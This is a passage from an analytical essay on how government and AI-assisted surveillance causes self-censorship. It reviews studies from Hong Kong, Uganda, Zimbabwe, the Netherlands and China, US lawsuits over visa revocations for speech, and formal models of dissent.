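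These studies may have observed the same behaviour in different ways. Wang and Mayer could see only public tweets, so a person who moved her arguments to a closed group of friends would seem to them to have fallen silent. Mak and colleagues asked people what they did, so they would have found her as active as before. Nearly 9 per cent of the Hong Kong accounts in the Twitter study had gone private, compared with 6.6 per cent in the random sample, although the figure for Taipei was higher still. If this explanation is right, the law pushed political talk out of public view more than it stopped it, so people could still encourage their friends but could no longer persuade strangers.

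The studies also covered different periods. Mak and colleagues surveyed people shortly after the law took effect, before most of the prosecutions, while Wang and Mayer's data ran for two years. Friends-only pages may have felt less safe over time. Hong Kong passed a further security law in March 2024, and a year later a resident said in Radio Free Asia's *Hong Kong ‘monitoring social media’ under year-old security law* (2025), "Now, I daren't leave comments on my friends' Facebook". One man's account can't establish a trend, but he had stopped commenting in the kind of space where Mak and colleagues had found activity.

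In universities, caution has spread from what people publish to what they study. Most of the students and academics whom Human Rights Watch (2024) interviewed said they regularly censored themselves on Hong Kong and Chinese politics in class, in articles, in grant applications and when choosing whom to invite to conferences. How much the law affected them depended on their subject, their career stage and who they were. Researchers who measure self-censorship by counting deleted posts would miss a scholar who never applies for a grant to study the protests.

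### Activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe

Surveys and tweets can show that people have gone quiet, but they reveal little about how a political movement changes when its members expect to be watched. For *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights*, Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. The interviewees were opposition politicians, journalists, human rights defenders and civil society leaders who knew or strongly suspected that their government had put them under surveillance.

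Many had softened what they said rather than stop speaking. A Ugandan who appeared on television said that station owners, fearing for themselves, had persuaded him to tone down his criticism, and that "now I have to talk in parables". The state did not need to threaten him again, because the station owners restrained him on its behalf. An artist in Zimbabwe had turned down well-paid work because it might have led to a clash with the authorities.

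Others relied on someone else to speak for them. One well-known Zimbabwean estimated that about a third of what he tweeted came from people in government, business and civil society who were afraid to say it themselves. Their information still reached the public, but many people depended on one man's willingness to take the risk.

The interviews are most informative about trust. Activists suspected that friends and colleagues were informers but could rarely prove or disprove it, so they began to suspect everyone. They also avoided organising by phone because they assumed the state was listening. One Zimbabwean said his group had given up planning large demonstrations and instead held small ones among trusted friends. Another said some people kept away from anyone they thought the state was watching.

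A movement can suffer this kind of damage even if its members still speak freely to people they trust, because a small group of friends is too few for a mass protest. Studies that count posts or refusals wouldn't detect the damage, so they may miss one of the main political effects of surveillance.

Murray and colleagues chose interviewees whom surveillance had already affected, so the interviews cannot show how common these reactions are among ordinary Ugandans and Zimbabweans. The interviewees faced informers, physical surveillance and digital monitoring together, and Murray and colleagues argue that nobody could sensibly separate the effects of the three. Fear of torture and disappearance strengthened them all. The same software might have had a much weaker effect in a country where the police answered to independent courts.

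### Approving of surveillance and holding back

Many people in authoritarian countries say they approve of surveillance. In the World Values Survey, 60.6 per cent of people in China and 31.6 per cent in Kazakhstan said that the government should definitely or probably have the right to monitor emails and other information exchanged online. A defender of these governments could argue that people who welcome monitoring are unlikely to be frightened by it.

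The list experiments make that hard to accept for China, where high approval exists alongside a great deal of self-censorship. Karpa suggests that people may approve of surveillance as a way of coping, since living under it constantly is less stressful if they believe it is right. If so, their approval would be partly a result of surveillance and could not show that surveillance does no harm.

A simpler possibility is that some people also lie about approving of government monitoring. Someone who won't tell a pollster what she thinks of the party has little reason to admit that she dislikes its monitoring. But lying probably doesn't explain all of the approval. If people overstated it by the same 16 to 22 points as their support for the government, true approval in China would still be about 39 to 45 per cent.

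Some people probably approve of surveillance sincerely and censor themselves anyway. A shopkeeper may want the police to read the messages of fraudsters and terrorists, but decide not to forward a joke about the president because she can't be sure the police will see the difference. American students answered similarly. Most said they were comfortable with monitoring for urgent threats, and about half said they did not share their true thoughts. So asking people whether they approve of surveillance reveals little about whether they censor themselves because of it.

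## Government monitoring of speech in democracies

People in a democracy can sue a government that monitors them and make its officials answer questions under oath. Some of the best evidence on whether an elected government's monitoring changes lawful speech therefore comes from two US lawsuits about noncitizens with opinions the government dislikes. There are good reasons to believe that some of them stopped voicing those opinions. It is much harder to tell how much AI contributed, because the government was also arresting people and publicly threatening to deport more.

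### How officials chose whom to deport

In January 2025 President Trump signed two executive orders, one to protect Americans from noncitizens who "espouse hateful ideology" and one to combat antisemitism. Two months later the American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued, arguing that the government was deporting foreign students and academics for supporting the Palestinians. *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a page by the professors' lawyers at the Knight Institute, reports that Judge William Young agreed after a trial. He ruled in September 2025 that the policy violated the First Amendment and was intended to chill speech.

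AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees'/Cross-Appellants' Principal and Response Brief* (2026) summarises the trial judge's findings, none of which the government explicitly contests on appeal. In March 2025, investigators at the Department of Homeland Security began looking for noncitizens who had joined campus protests. They took more than 5,000 names from the website of Canary Mission, which lists people it considers anti-American, anti-Israel or antisemitic. A "Tiger Team" of analysts then wrote reports on about 200 protesters, repeating accusations that nobody had checked. The department used these reports to make referrals to the State Department, which decided whether to revoke a visa or declare a permanent resident deportable.

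One report concerned Rümeysa Öztürk, a doctoral student at Tufts University. It included an article she had co-written criticising the university president's response to student resolutions on divestment and the treatment of protesters. In a memo, the State Department recommended revoking her visa but conceded that Homeland Security had supplied no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported a terrorist organisation. John Armstrong, the official who approved the revocation, wrote "actions, not words" in the margin. He had received no formal guidance on what counted as antisemitism or support for terrorism, and he thought calling Israel an "apartheid state" could be grounds for deportation.

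Secretary of State Marco Rubio suggested that most of the first 300 or so visa revocations were related to pro-Palestinian protests. The United States has about 1.5 million foreign students, so at most about one in 5,000 of them had lost a visa. But this low rate would not have reassured a student who had signed a critical article, since Öztürk had apparently done little more. Young found that officials meant "to target a few for speaking out" and frighten others into silence. Karpa describes similar selective punishment in authoritarian states.

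### What AI contributed

The second lawsuit, filed in October 2025 against the State Department and Homeland Security, centres on AI. The plaintiffs are three unions, the American Federation of Teachers, the Communications Workers of America and the United Automobile Workers (UAW), which represents many graduate students. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to search noncitizens' online speech for views it dislikes, and that the government's systems could process the activity of all 55 million visa holders.

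The main evidence that the US government uses AI to review visa holders' social media is a March 2025 Axios report. Citing senior State Department officials, it described an initiative called "Catch and Revoke" that included "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. Official documents confirm that the initiative exists and that the government checks social media on a large scale. In June 2025 the State Department extended stricter vetting to everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and in December it added skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families.

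Purchasing documents also show which tools the government wanted. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) justified buying software from Penlink by saying that it found patterns and that doing so "would not be feasible through manual searches alone". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns against such tools, reports in *Stop the Chill* (2026) that ICE also sought contractors in 2025 to analyse "social media sentiment" with AI. But these documents cannot show whether software picked out anyone who later lost a visa.

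According to the AAUP's account of the trial findings, most of the targets' names came from a website, and people wrote the reports. The AAUP mentions no AI tool in describing how officials chose their targets. If AI played a part in the cases the court examined most closely, it was probably not the deciding factor.

AI may have mattered more for the fear it caused, because a student who believes that software reads every account can't hope that officials will overlook hers. The government encouraged that belief. In April 2025, US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which handles green cards and work permits, posted that "EVERYONE should be on notice" and that its social media vetting "never stops". That October, the State Department revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of Charlie Kirk and published examples of the comments.

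Noncitizens in the United States faced every condition that Penney thinks strengthens a chilling effect, including a personal threat from someone powerful. A large effect is therefore plausible, but for the same reason nobody can use this case to estimate how much AI monitoring would have silenced people without the arrests.

### People who deleted posts or stopped speaking

Judge Young heard from senior officials and from leaders and members of the two academic associations. The Knight Institute describes noncitizen students and academics who pulled out of conferences, stayed home from protests and withdrew from other public advocacy. Unlike survey respondents, trial witnesses face cross-examination, so their accounts deserve some weight. But the associations had a reason to call people whom the policy had affected, and a trial does not measure how many others reacted the same way.

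The unions surveyed their members about the monitoring. According to beSpacific's *Labor Unions, EFF Sue Trump Administration to Stop Ideological Surveillance*, more than 60 per cent of UAW respondents and over 30 per cent of CWA respondents who knew about the monitoring said they had changed their social media activity because of it. Among noncitizens who knew about it, the figures were over 80 per cent for the UAW and over 40 per cent for the CWA.

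These percentages exclude members who did not reply and respondents who had not heard of the monitoring. Suppose a union has 100,000 members, 1,000 answer the survey, 500 of those know about the programme, and 300 of them have changed what they post. The survey would report 60 per cent, based on evidence of a change in only 300 people. Members who were frightened or angry may have been more likely to answer, although the most frightened may have avoided a survey about surveillance. The question also named the programme as the cause, a flaw shared by the Swiss and school surveys.

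The figures suggest that some American citizens also changed their behavior. Otherwise, roughly three-quarters of the respondents who knew of the monitoring would have to be noncitizens, which seems unlikely, especially for the CWA. The complaint alleges that citizens kept quiet to avoid drawing attention to foreign relatives, friends and colleagues.

Union members said they had refrained from posting, deleted posts and closed accounts, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that represents the unions. EFF reports that they most often changed what they said about the Trump administration and its policies. Some also avoided rallies or stopped identifying themselves publicly with their union, and one decided not to report stolen wages.

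That last case shows that fear of one kind of monitoring can spread to unrelated activities. A wage claim has nothing to do with Israel or Charlie Kirk, and the government had not said it would deport anyone for making one. The worker may have wanted to avoid attention from any official. An employer who underpays foreign staff would benefit from that caution without monitoring anyone.

### The government's reasons

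The government says it is protecting Americans. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote that a visa is a privilege and that people who advocate violence and terrorism should lose it. After the unions sued, a State Department spokesman said the department would keep revoking the visas of people who put citizens' safety at risk. Rubio has also relied on a 1952 law that allows the government to deport noncitizens whose presence has "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge finds Trump officials unlawfully targeted noncitizens for deportation over Gaza protests*.

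Part of this argument is strong. Congress has made endorsing terrorist activity a ground for deportation, and few people would want a government to ignore a visa holder who publicly calls for an attack. If monitoring stops someone from posting such a call, it serves the law's purpose.

However, officials applied these ideas to much more than support for violence. According to a press report cited by the unions, officers received guidance in March 2026 for deciding green card applications. The guidance included "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine" among its examples of posts that should count heavily against an applicant. A student who wants to criticise Israel's conduct of a war, without praising Hamas, can't tell from such an example what she may safely write. Her safest choice is to avoid the subject, which means officials deter critics as well as terrorists.

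In court the government has mostly argued instead that judges should not hear the case. In its reply brief, the U.S. government (2026) contended that the order the unions want would interfere with immigration enforcement in ways that three provisions of immigration law forbid. It also contended that the unions lack *standing*, meaning they have not suffered the kind of injury that entitles someone to sue.

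### Why American courts have rejected such claims

Courts have dismissed many challenges to surveillance for lack of standing, and the leading case is *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). In the late 1960s the US Army collected information on civilian protesters, much of it from newspapers and public meetings. Several people under surveillance sued, arguing that the programme's existence deterred them and others from political activity. The Supreme Court rejected the claim by five votes to four.

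The majority accepted that government action can violate the First Amendment by deterring speech as well as by banning it. In the Court's earlier cases, however, the government had forbidden people to do something or compelled them to do it, whereas the Army had only gathered information. The protesters feared that the Army might one day misuse that information, but the majority considered this too speculative. A person who sues must show "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm". Otherwise, the majority reasoned, anyone who disliked a government programme could ask judges to supervise it.

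In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), decided a few months before Snowden's leaks began, the Court applied similar reasoning to the NSA. Lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations said they had to assume that the agency was intercepting their calls, but they could not prove it. Some had paid to travel so they could talk to people in person. The Court held that people can't create standing to sue by spending money to avoid a harm that may never happen.

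In *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, Eddington (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a closed loop in which people can't challenge surveillance unless they prove that it affects them, and can't prove it because the government keeps the surveillance secret. Eddington adds that the government has never measured surveillance's effect on speech. When an official oversight board asked whether one NSA programme had chilled speech, the government replied that it had "no reliable way" to find out.

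Self-censorship is also hard to prove in court, even when the surveillance is public. An employee who deletes her complaint deletes the best evidence that she meant to make it, and someone bold enough to sue the government does not look intimidated. In *Laird*, the protesters' own lawyer conceded that the Army had not frightened his clients. The majority replied that they could not sue on behalf of people it had frightened.

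Eddington argues that the studies of Wikipedia and Google after Snowden's leaks have now proved the chilling effects that the Court called speculative. The studies do make those effects harder to dismiss. But the law of standing requires identifying a particular person who stopped reading, and Eddington concedes that a fall in page views cannot do that. He therefore hopes that Congress, rather than the courts, will act.

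### Whether recent rulings depart from *Laird*

On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed the unions' case to proceed. He thought it "objectively reasonable" for noncitizens to hold back disfavoured opinions, given the government's well-publicised crackdown and the "credible threat" of action against them (EFF, *A Victory for Freedom of Speech Online*, 2026).

This is consistent with *Laird*, which left standing open to people who face a threat of specific future harm. The Army had not threatened to punish anyone for attending a meeting, whereas American officials have said they will revoke visas over speech and then done so. The public threats that made the programme frightening also gave the unions their best argument for standing. A government that monitored the same accounts and said nothing would frighten fewer people, but those it did frighten would find it much harder to sue.

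Hellerstein also found that the unions could sue both for their members and for harm to themselves. This partly answers the objection that self-censorship leaves no evidence. A frightened member may have none to show a judge, but her union can show that people have stopped attending meetings, turned down leadership posts or decided not to join. It can also sue on behalf of members who do not want to be named in a lawsuit against the government that controls their visas.

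Other judges have reached similar conclusions. Global Freedom of Expression (2025), a project at Columbia University, describes an early ruling in the AAUP case that found both kinds of standing. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to dismiss a suit by Stanford's student newspaper and two noncitizen students (*Order Denying Motion to Dismiss*). A month earlier a judge in Washington had temporarily blocked a policy that probably targeted people for their work on social media moderation, according to Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy*.

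These are all trial courts, which cannot overrule *Laird*. Their reasoning would also do little to help an American citizen who deletes a post just because she has heard that government software scans posts like hers. She faces no deportation and nobody has threatened her, so a court would probably still call her fear speculative.

Plaintiffs who have standing can still lose. In 2019 two documentary film organisations challenged a rule requiring visa applicants to disclose their social media accounts. A federal judge dismissed the case in the *Memorandum Opinion* (2023), holding that the claims failed because Congress and the president have wide discretion over immigration. The unions could later lose for the same reason.

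Both main cases are ongoing. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* shows no ruling on the merits of the unions' claims as of mid-November 2026. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so Hellerstein's decision does not establish that the government used AI as they describe. The unions may learn more if the case proceeds and the government has to hand over documents.

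In the AAUP case, Young declared the deportation policy unconstitutional in January 2026 and set it aside. He also created a way for the associations' members to challenge sudden changes to their immigration status, but the appeals court has suspended it. By late November, both sides had finished their written arguments on appeal and were waiting for a hearing date. A noncitizen deciding whether to post something today therefore has a favourable ruling, but a higher court could still reverse it, and a deportation could be very hard to undo.

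### Live facial recognition at a London protest

Facial recognition can identify people who express their views by attending a protest, even if they never post anything online. Police in London first used it live at a protest on 16 May 2026, during a demonstration against immigration, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. British police forces generally defend these systems as a quick way to find wanted people in a crowd.

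Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, fears that such screening will make mass surveillance normal and damage free speech and freedom of association. This is a prediction that one deployment cannot confirm. People with no reason to be on a watchlist may march as before, particularly if they trust the police to ignore their faces, but less trusting people will wonder who is on the list and whether the police will keep a record of them.

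People's views on police scanning a protest, such as an anti-immigration march, may depend on whether they support the protest. American monitoring has also covered more than one side of politics. In 2021, a unit of the US Postal Service used AI-enabled tools to follow posts about anti-lockdown protests on right-leaning platforms, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Activists and police in The Hague

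*How do the increasing use of digital and AI-technology impact protests?* (Storbeck, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) summarises Dutch research on what protesters do when they expect surveillance. The researchers observed protests in The Hague by the climate group Extinction Rebellion, known there for blocking a motorway, and interviewed activists, police officers, journalists, campaign groups and the ombudsman.

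They found the expected link between surveillance technology and reluctance to protest, but also found that some activists reacted with *hyper-alertness* (extreme caution) or *hyper-transparency* (extreme openness). A hyper-alert activist might leave her phone at home and tell only close friends what she is planning. A hyper-transparent one might announce the plan under her own name, reasoning that the police will find out anyway.

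Neither the cautious nor the open activists have stopped protesting, so a study that counted people at a blockade would find no effect on them. Their movement may still suffer, because cautious members will see open ones as a danger to everyone, while open members may think the secrecy puts newcomers off. Storbeck and colleagues think activists have to manage this tension, which could affect how powerful their protests are. The activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe faced far worse threats, but they too had trouble working together once they expected to be watched.

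The police in The Hague reacted in the same two ways, since protesters also have cameras. Storbeck and colleagues give the example of officers who wear balaclavas to protect their privacy. Protesters may find masked officers more threatening and become warier, so surveillance can make a protest tenser even when neither side intends it.

According to Storbeck and colleagues, police forces adopt this technology because they are short of staff and money while the number of protests has grown. Police also have to keep protesters safe and prevent disorder, and some tools help with this without identifying anyone, such as software that estimates a crowd's size and density. Facial recognition is more intrusive, and an activist who sees a camera usually can't tell which kind of software it uses.

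Like the interviews in Uganda and Zimbabwe, the Dutch study cannot show how common these reactions are or what the activists would have done without the cameras. Blocking a motorway can also be illegal, so some of the conduct that surveillance deters in The Hague is conduct the police are entitled to stop. But activists who stay off the road because a camera might recognise them may also stay away from the lawful rally beside it.

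## How self-censorship shifts power

A government that jails its critics has to pay for police and prisons, and an employer that fires people for complaining has to pay to replace them. When people censor themselves, the government or employer gets much of the obedience it wanted without those costs, leaving it more money to enforce further demands.

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models this process mathematically. The authority in the model may be a government, an employer or a social media platform.

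### When people speak and when they hold back

Each person in the model has a level of *desired dissent*, δ, from 0 (no complaint) to 1 (wants to oppose the authority as strongly as possible). She can express all, some or none of it. Her *boldness*, β, is how much she values acting on her views compared with avoiding punishment.

The authority has three settings. Its *tolerance*, τ, is the most dissent it leaves unpunished. Its *severity*, ψ, is how harshly it punishes, and its *surveillance*, ν, is the chance that it notices even the mildest remark. Stronger dissent attracts more attention, so the chance that the authority notices an act with dissent level *a* is

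ν + (1 − ν) × *a*

If ν is 0.3, the authority has a 65 per cent chance of noticing a complaint at level 0.5, and it always notices dissent at level 1.

Suppose first that punishment is *uniform*, so every violation the authority notices earns the same penalty. A government that withdraws press access from any reporter it considers hostile punishes in this way. Someone who wants to go beyond the tolerated level will then either say everything she wants to or retreat to that level, because a half-hearted violation brings the same penalty as a full one. She speaks out if the satisfaction she gains is greater than the punishment she expects:

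β × (δ − τ) > ψ × (ν + (1 − ν) × δ)

Solving this for δ gives the threshold at which self-censorship turns into open defiance:

*d* = (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

People whose desired dissent lies between τ and *d* censor themselves, and people above *d* defy the authority. The table shows the result for a tolerance of 0.2 and a severity of 1.

| Boldness | Surveillance | Desired dissent of those who censor themselves | Desired dissent of those who defy |
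|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.54 | above 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.20 to 0.68 | above 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.3 or 0.9 | everyone above 0.20 | nobody |

Suppose the employee with a complaint about her manager has a boldness of 2 and a desired dissent of 0.6, while her company tolerates only complaints about the heating. Sending the complaint about her manager would gain her 0.8. With surveillance at 0.3, she expects a punishment of 0.72, which is less than the gain, so she sends it. After the company installs software that raises surveillance to 0.9, she expects a punishment of 0.96, so she complains about the heating instead.

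Halving everyone's boldness has a larger effect than tripling surveillance, because it ends open defiance. Nobody defies the authority unless their boldness, β, is greater than ψ/(1 − τ), which is 1.25 here. This threshold does not depend on surveillance, because the authority notices the most extreme dissent anyway. In this version of the model, better monitoring therefore silences people with moderately strong objections, while the boldest and angriest carry on. The visible opposition may then look more extreme than the opposition as a whole.

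### Penalties that fit the offence

Many authorities punish in proportion to the offence. A speeding fine rises with the speed, and a platform may remove a mildly abusive post but ban someone who keeps writing worse ones. A small violation is then less likely to attract attention and costs less if it does, so it may be worth the risk. People with stronger views say more than the authority tolerates but less than they would like, and stop at

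½ × (τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ))

For someone with a boldness of 0.9, and the same tolerance and severity as before, this limit is 0.53 when surveillance is 0.3. If her desired dissent is below the limit, she expresses it fully, and if it is higher, she tones it down to 0.53. Under uniform punishment she would have retreated to 0.2. The difference is partly due to the proportional penalty being lighter, but the pattern also changes, with moderate critics now speaking freely and the strongest critics softening what they say.

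Daymude and colleagues suggest that this explains the popularity of "lying flat", a 2021 Chinese meme about weariness with overwork. It spread mostly online, where the stakes were low. Activists who told Murray and colleagues that they had softened their criticism probably made a similar calculation.

Mild criticism survives in this way partly because the authority misses some of it. If surveillance rises to 0.9, the same person's limit falls from 0.53 to 0.2, the tolerated level. An employer that has always given light penalties for light offences could therefore silence moderate critics by starting to read every message, without changing its rules.

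### How early compliance makes strict rules cheap

In theory, an authority can always silence everyone by tolerating no dissent, detecting all of it and threatening a harsh enough penalty. It then never has to carry out the threat. But few authorities could introduce such a policy overnight, and none knows exactly how bold its people are.

Daymude and colleagues therefore simulated an authority that starts with moderate settings and learns by trial and error. In each round, it slightly changes its tolerance, severity or surveillance, and keeps the change if it reduces the combined total of dissent people express and punishment the authority hands out.

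In one simulation run with 100,000 people, almost everyone said what they wanted at first. Punishing them all would have taken too many resources, so the authority became more tolerant until it allowed everything. It then lowered its tolerance a little at a time while increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment. The strongest critics gave up a small amount of dissent to stay within the limit, then a little more each time the limit fell. The boldest held out longer, but by then they were few enough for the authority to punish.

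When people obey a rule before anyone is punished, enforcing it takes fewer resources, which makes harsher penalties more practical. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 400 of whom would break a new rule against criticising managers, and each punishment takes one unit of the company's resources. Punishing all 400 would take 400 units, but if 390 of them obey in advance, the total falls to 10. The company could then make the penalty ten times harsher, using ten units per punishment, and still need only 100.

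Stricter rules can increase defiance if penalties don't also become harsher. In the first example in the table, cutting tolerance from 0.2 to 0 lowers the threshold for defiance from 0.54 to 0.23. Complying now means saying nothing, so more people choose to defy the rules. The simulated authority avoids this by tightening all its controls, including penalties, at the same time.

Daymude and colleagues compare the simulation run to Mao Zedong's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, in which the Chinese government invited criticism and then sent thousands of critics to penal camps and labour exile. They also quote the historian Timothy Snyder's advice, "Do not obey in advance". In their simulations, when people were bold enough and had a moderate amount to complain about, the authority almost never found a policy that silenced them and ended up tolerating nearly all dissent.

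The advice is hard to follow because the first people to refuse take most of the punishment, while everyone benefits if the authority backs down. The simulated process is also slow. Each round stands for days or weeks, so 5,000 rounds cover between about 14 years and almost a century. In that time, a country may change governments several times, and most employees will have changed jobs.

### What the model assumes away

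The model assumes that the authority spends resources on punishing people but not on watching them. This assumption fit the East German secret police poorly, since they relied on a large network of informers. It is more realistic now that software can read every message at little extra cost.

A more serious omission is that the model has no false positives. The authority punishes only people who have exceeded its tolerance, so the fear at the centre of Schauer's theory, that a fallible system will punish lawful speech, cannot arise. People in the model may still misjudge the rules and hold back further than they need to.

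The people in the model also cannot leave, whereas an employee can resign and a user can close an account. Their boldness and opinions never change, and they decide alone. In a preliminary extension, Daymude and colleagues let people's views or boldness move towards the average of those around them. The few bold dissenters usually moved towards the cautious majority, unless they were exceptionally well connected.

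According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Boldness is key to avoiding self-censorship, model shows* (2026), the model also leaves out people who support the authority, and its creators lack data to test it because nobody can observe what people would have said without an authority. They point instead to real events that fit the model, such as the fall in Wikipedia traffic after the Snowden leaks, but almost any theory of deterrence would predict that fall. The model is most useful for showing how early obedience *could* lead to stricter rules, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

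### How silence hides a shared opinion

People look at what others are doing before they take a risk, because joining a crowd is safer than starting one. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must act before she does.

Take ten colleagues who would all like to protest against a new scanner, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 walks out alone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1, their example brings out the person with threshold 2, and soon all ten are outside. At each step:

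number protesting next = number of people whose threshold is no higher than the number protesting now

Now suppose a notice about monitoring makes the person with threshold 1 slightly more cautious, raising her threshold to 2. The first person still walks out, but everyone else is waiting for at least two others, so nobody joins.

The group's average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a tiny average effect, like those in the Swiss experiment, could have a large political result. The same average effect could also change very little, because if the notice had frightened the person with threshold 9 instead, the other nine would still have protested. The average effect of monitoring is therefore not enough to predict how it will affect a protest.

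This example exaggerates how fragile protests are, because it assumes people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to such small differences. If one of the two people with threshold 2 had walked out early on an impulse, the other eight would have followed.

A manager who sees one of ten employees protest will probably conclude that the other nine are content. Granovetter warned against this inference. The employees may make the same mistake about one another, especially if they have all been writing cheerful messages for the monitoring software. Moving to a private channel does not fully solve the problem, because people outside the channel cannot tell how many are in it.

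*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) applies similar reasoning to revolutions. In Kuran's theory, people choose which side to support in public by weighing the rewards of being on the popular side against the discomfort of hiding what they think. While the opposition looks weak, many people who dislike the government support it in public, which keeps the opposition looking weak. A minor event that makes the opposition seem slightly larger can persuade a few of them to switch, and then others follow.

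Iran is his main example. In September 1977 a CIA study called the country an island of stability, and 16 months later the Shah had fled. Until the last few weeks, the Soviet Union also seems to have expected him to stay in power. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out.

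Self-censorship can therefore strengthen a government for years and still leave it vulnerable to a sudden collapse. Kuran thinks new revolutionary governments understand this, which is one reason they repress people so quickly, including some who risked their lives for the revolution. But no one can use his theory to predict which governments are about to fall, because a quiet country may be full of hidden opponents, or most of its people may be fairly satisfied.

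### Room to experiment

Societies also change because some people break the rules and others come to see that the rules were wrong. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress*, a July 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Penney argue that AI surveillance could prevent this.

People once considered same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana immoral, and the law banned both. Many people then came to see them as morally acceptable while they were still illegal, and finally the law changed. Schneier and Penney, who use these examples, argue that the change required a counterculture able to experiment and show others that morality could change. They expect future systems to detect minor offences, fine people immediately and add the offences to their official records, which would leave little room for such a counterculture.

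Their argument exposes a weakness in the idea of benign deterrence. Schauer's distinction takes the law as it stands. Where the law banned gay relationships in 1960, if a man avoided meeting his boyfriend because the police might be watching, the deterrence would count as benign. Asking what human rights law protects helps only with rights that people have already recognised, and in 1960 few people recognised a right to gay relationships.

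Schneier and Penney chose cases in which many readers now think the rule-breakers were right. The same privacy protects people who defraud pensioners or abuse their partners, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which rule-breakers later generations will admire. Their argument is therefore better at showing that perfect enforcement has a hidden downside than at showing which laws governments should leave partly unenforced.

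Schneier and Penney also go too far in saying that social progress becomes "impossible" where surveillance chills such experiments. Gay people formed relationships and political movements despite hostile police, and a country can learn from a neighbour that has already changed its law. They reply that AI is far more thorough than the FBI's wiretaps, informants and paper index cards, and has no real historical precedent. If so, no historical case can show how much experimentation would survive.

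*Chilling Effects of Trump's War on Free Speech*, an earlier essay on Schneier on Security, adds that the conformity Penney describes can change a society without a popular mandate. If museums and universities start presenting the views they think a government prefers, the public will hear those views more often, even though no legislature has voted to require it.

### What rulers lose when people hide their views

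A ruler who frightens people into silence also stops hearing what they think. Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) uses this problem to explain why authoritarian governments set up petition systems and run opinion polls that only officials may read. These governments want to know what the public thinks without letting citizens learn what other citizens think.

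The people at the top of an institution lose the most from self-censorship. When employees delete their complaints about a manager, the manager benefits, but the directors may not learn about a falsified safety test until someone is hurt. Self-censorship can thus shift power from the people who run an institution to those who control what they hear. A government may also lose its best-informed critics, since in Kazakhstan the reminder of surveillance mainly silenced people who followed foreign media.

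The political scientist Eddie Yang doubts that AI can get round this problem by working out what people believe from the traces they leave. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he describes a "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". Censorship software is trained on what people write, and under heavy repression they write less of what it is meant to catch, which leaves less to train it on. In an experiment with Chinese data, Yang found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand.

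People also invent codes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Chinese users who replace sensitive words with puns, euphemisms and words that sound the same. If people start calling a protest "the picnic", the software has to learn the new meaning, and it may then flag messages about actual picnics.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, argues that better engineering will not remove such errors, because real threats are rare, people adapt to surveillance, and officials have reasons to manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them. A government can only choose between missing more opponents and accusing more loyal citizens.

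These limits may be weaker than they were when Yang ran his experiment. Today's language models are trained on text from around the world, much of it from countries where people criticise governments openly, so they may recognise sarcasm or a new pun without many local examples. They still cannot detect complaints that people never write down, and they will have difficulty detecting whether praise for a leader is sincere.

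### Whether digital surveillance has strengthened autocrats

A government can also learn a great deal from what people do, even when they say nothing. Under China's Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance network, an automatic alert is triggered when a blacklisted petitioner books a train to Beijing, and local officers go to stop the journey.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that a dictator who cannot distinguish determined opponents from mildly discontented people has to keep most of them reasonably happy, for example by paying for welfare and public services. Once the dictator can identify the determined opponents, arresting them is cheaper than keeping most people happy. In the example of the ten colleagues, an employer who knew which one had threshold 0 could prevent the protest by dismissing that person, and would have less reason to listen to the other nine.

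Xu tested this by comparing Chinese counties that received the surveillance systems earlier with those that received them later or not at all. The first phase of the project built population databases, tracked identity cards and monitored the internet. Counties in areas that had completed this phase by 2005 later spent between 4 and 12 per cent more on police, courts and prosecutors than they otherwise would have, depending on the method Xu used. Their welfare and agricultural spending grew more slowly than elsewhere. This shortfall was larger than the extra security spending, so a transfer of money between the budgets doesn't fully explain it.

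A second phase added street cameras, and later facial recognition. The number of recorded political prisoners almost doubled in the pilot counties. The increase was about one prisoner a year for every ten counties, or roughly 60 a year across the 660 pilots. The true number may be higher, because the records rely on cases that human rights groups hear about. These counties also had fewer hospital beds and produced less grain than Xu's comparison would predict, though there was no clear effect on schools or welfare centres.

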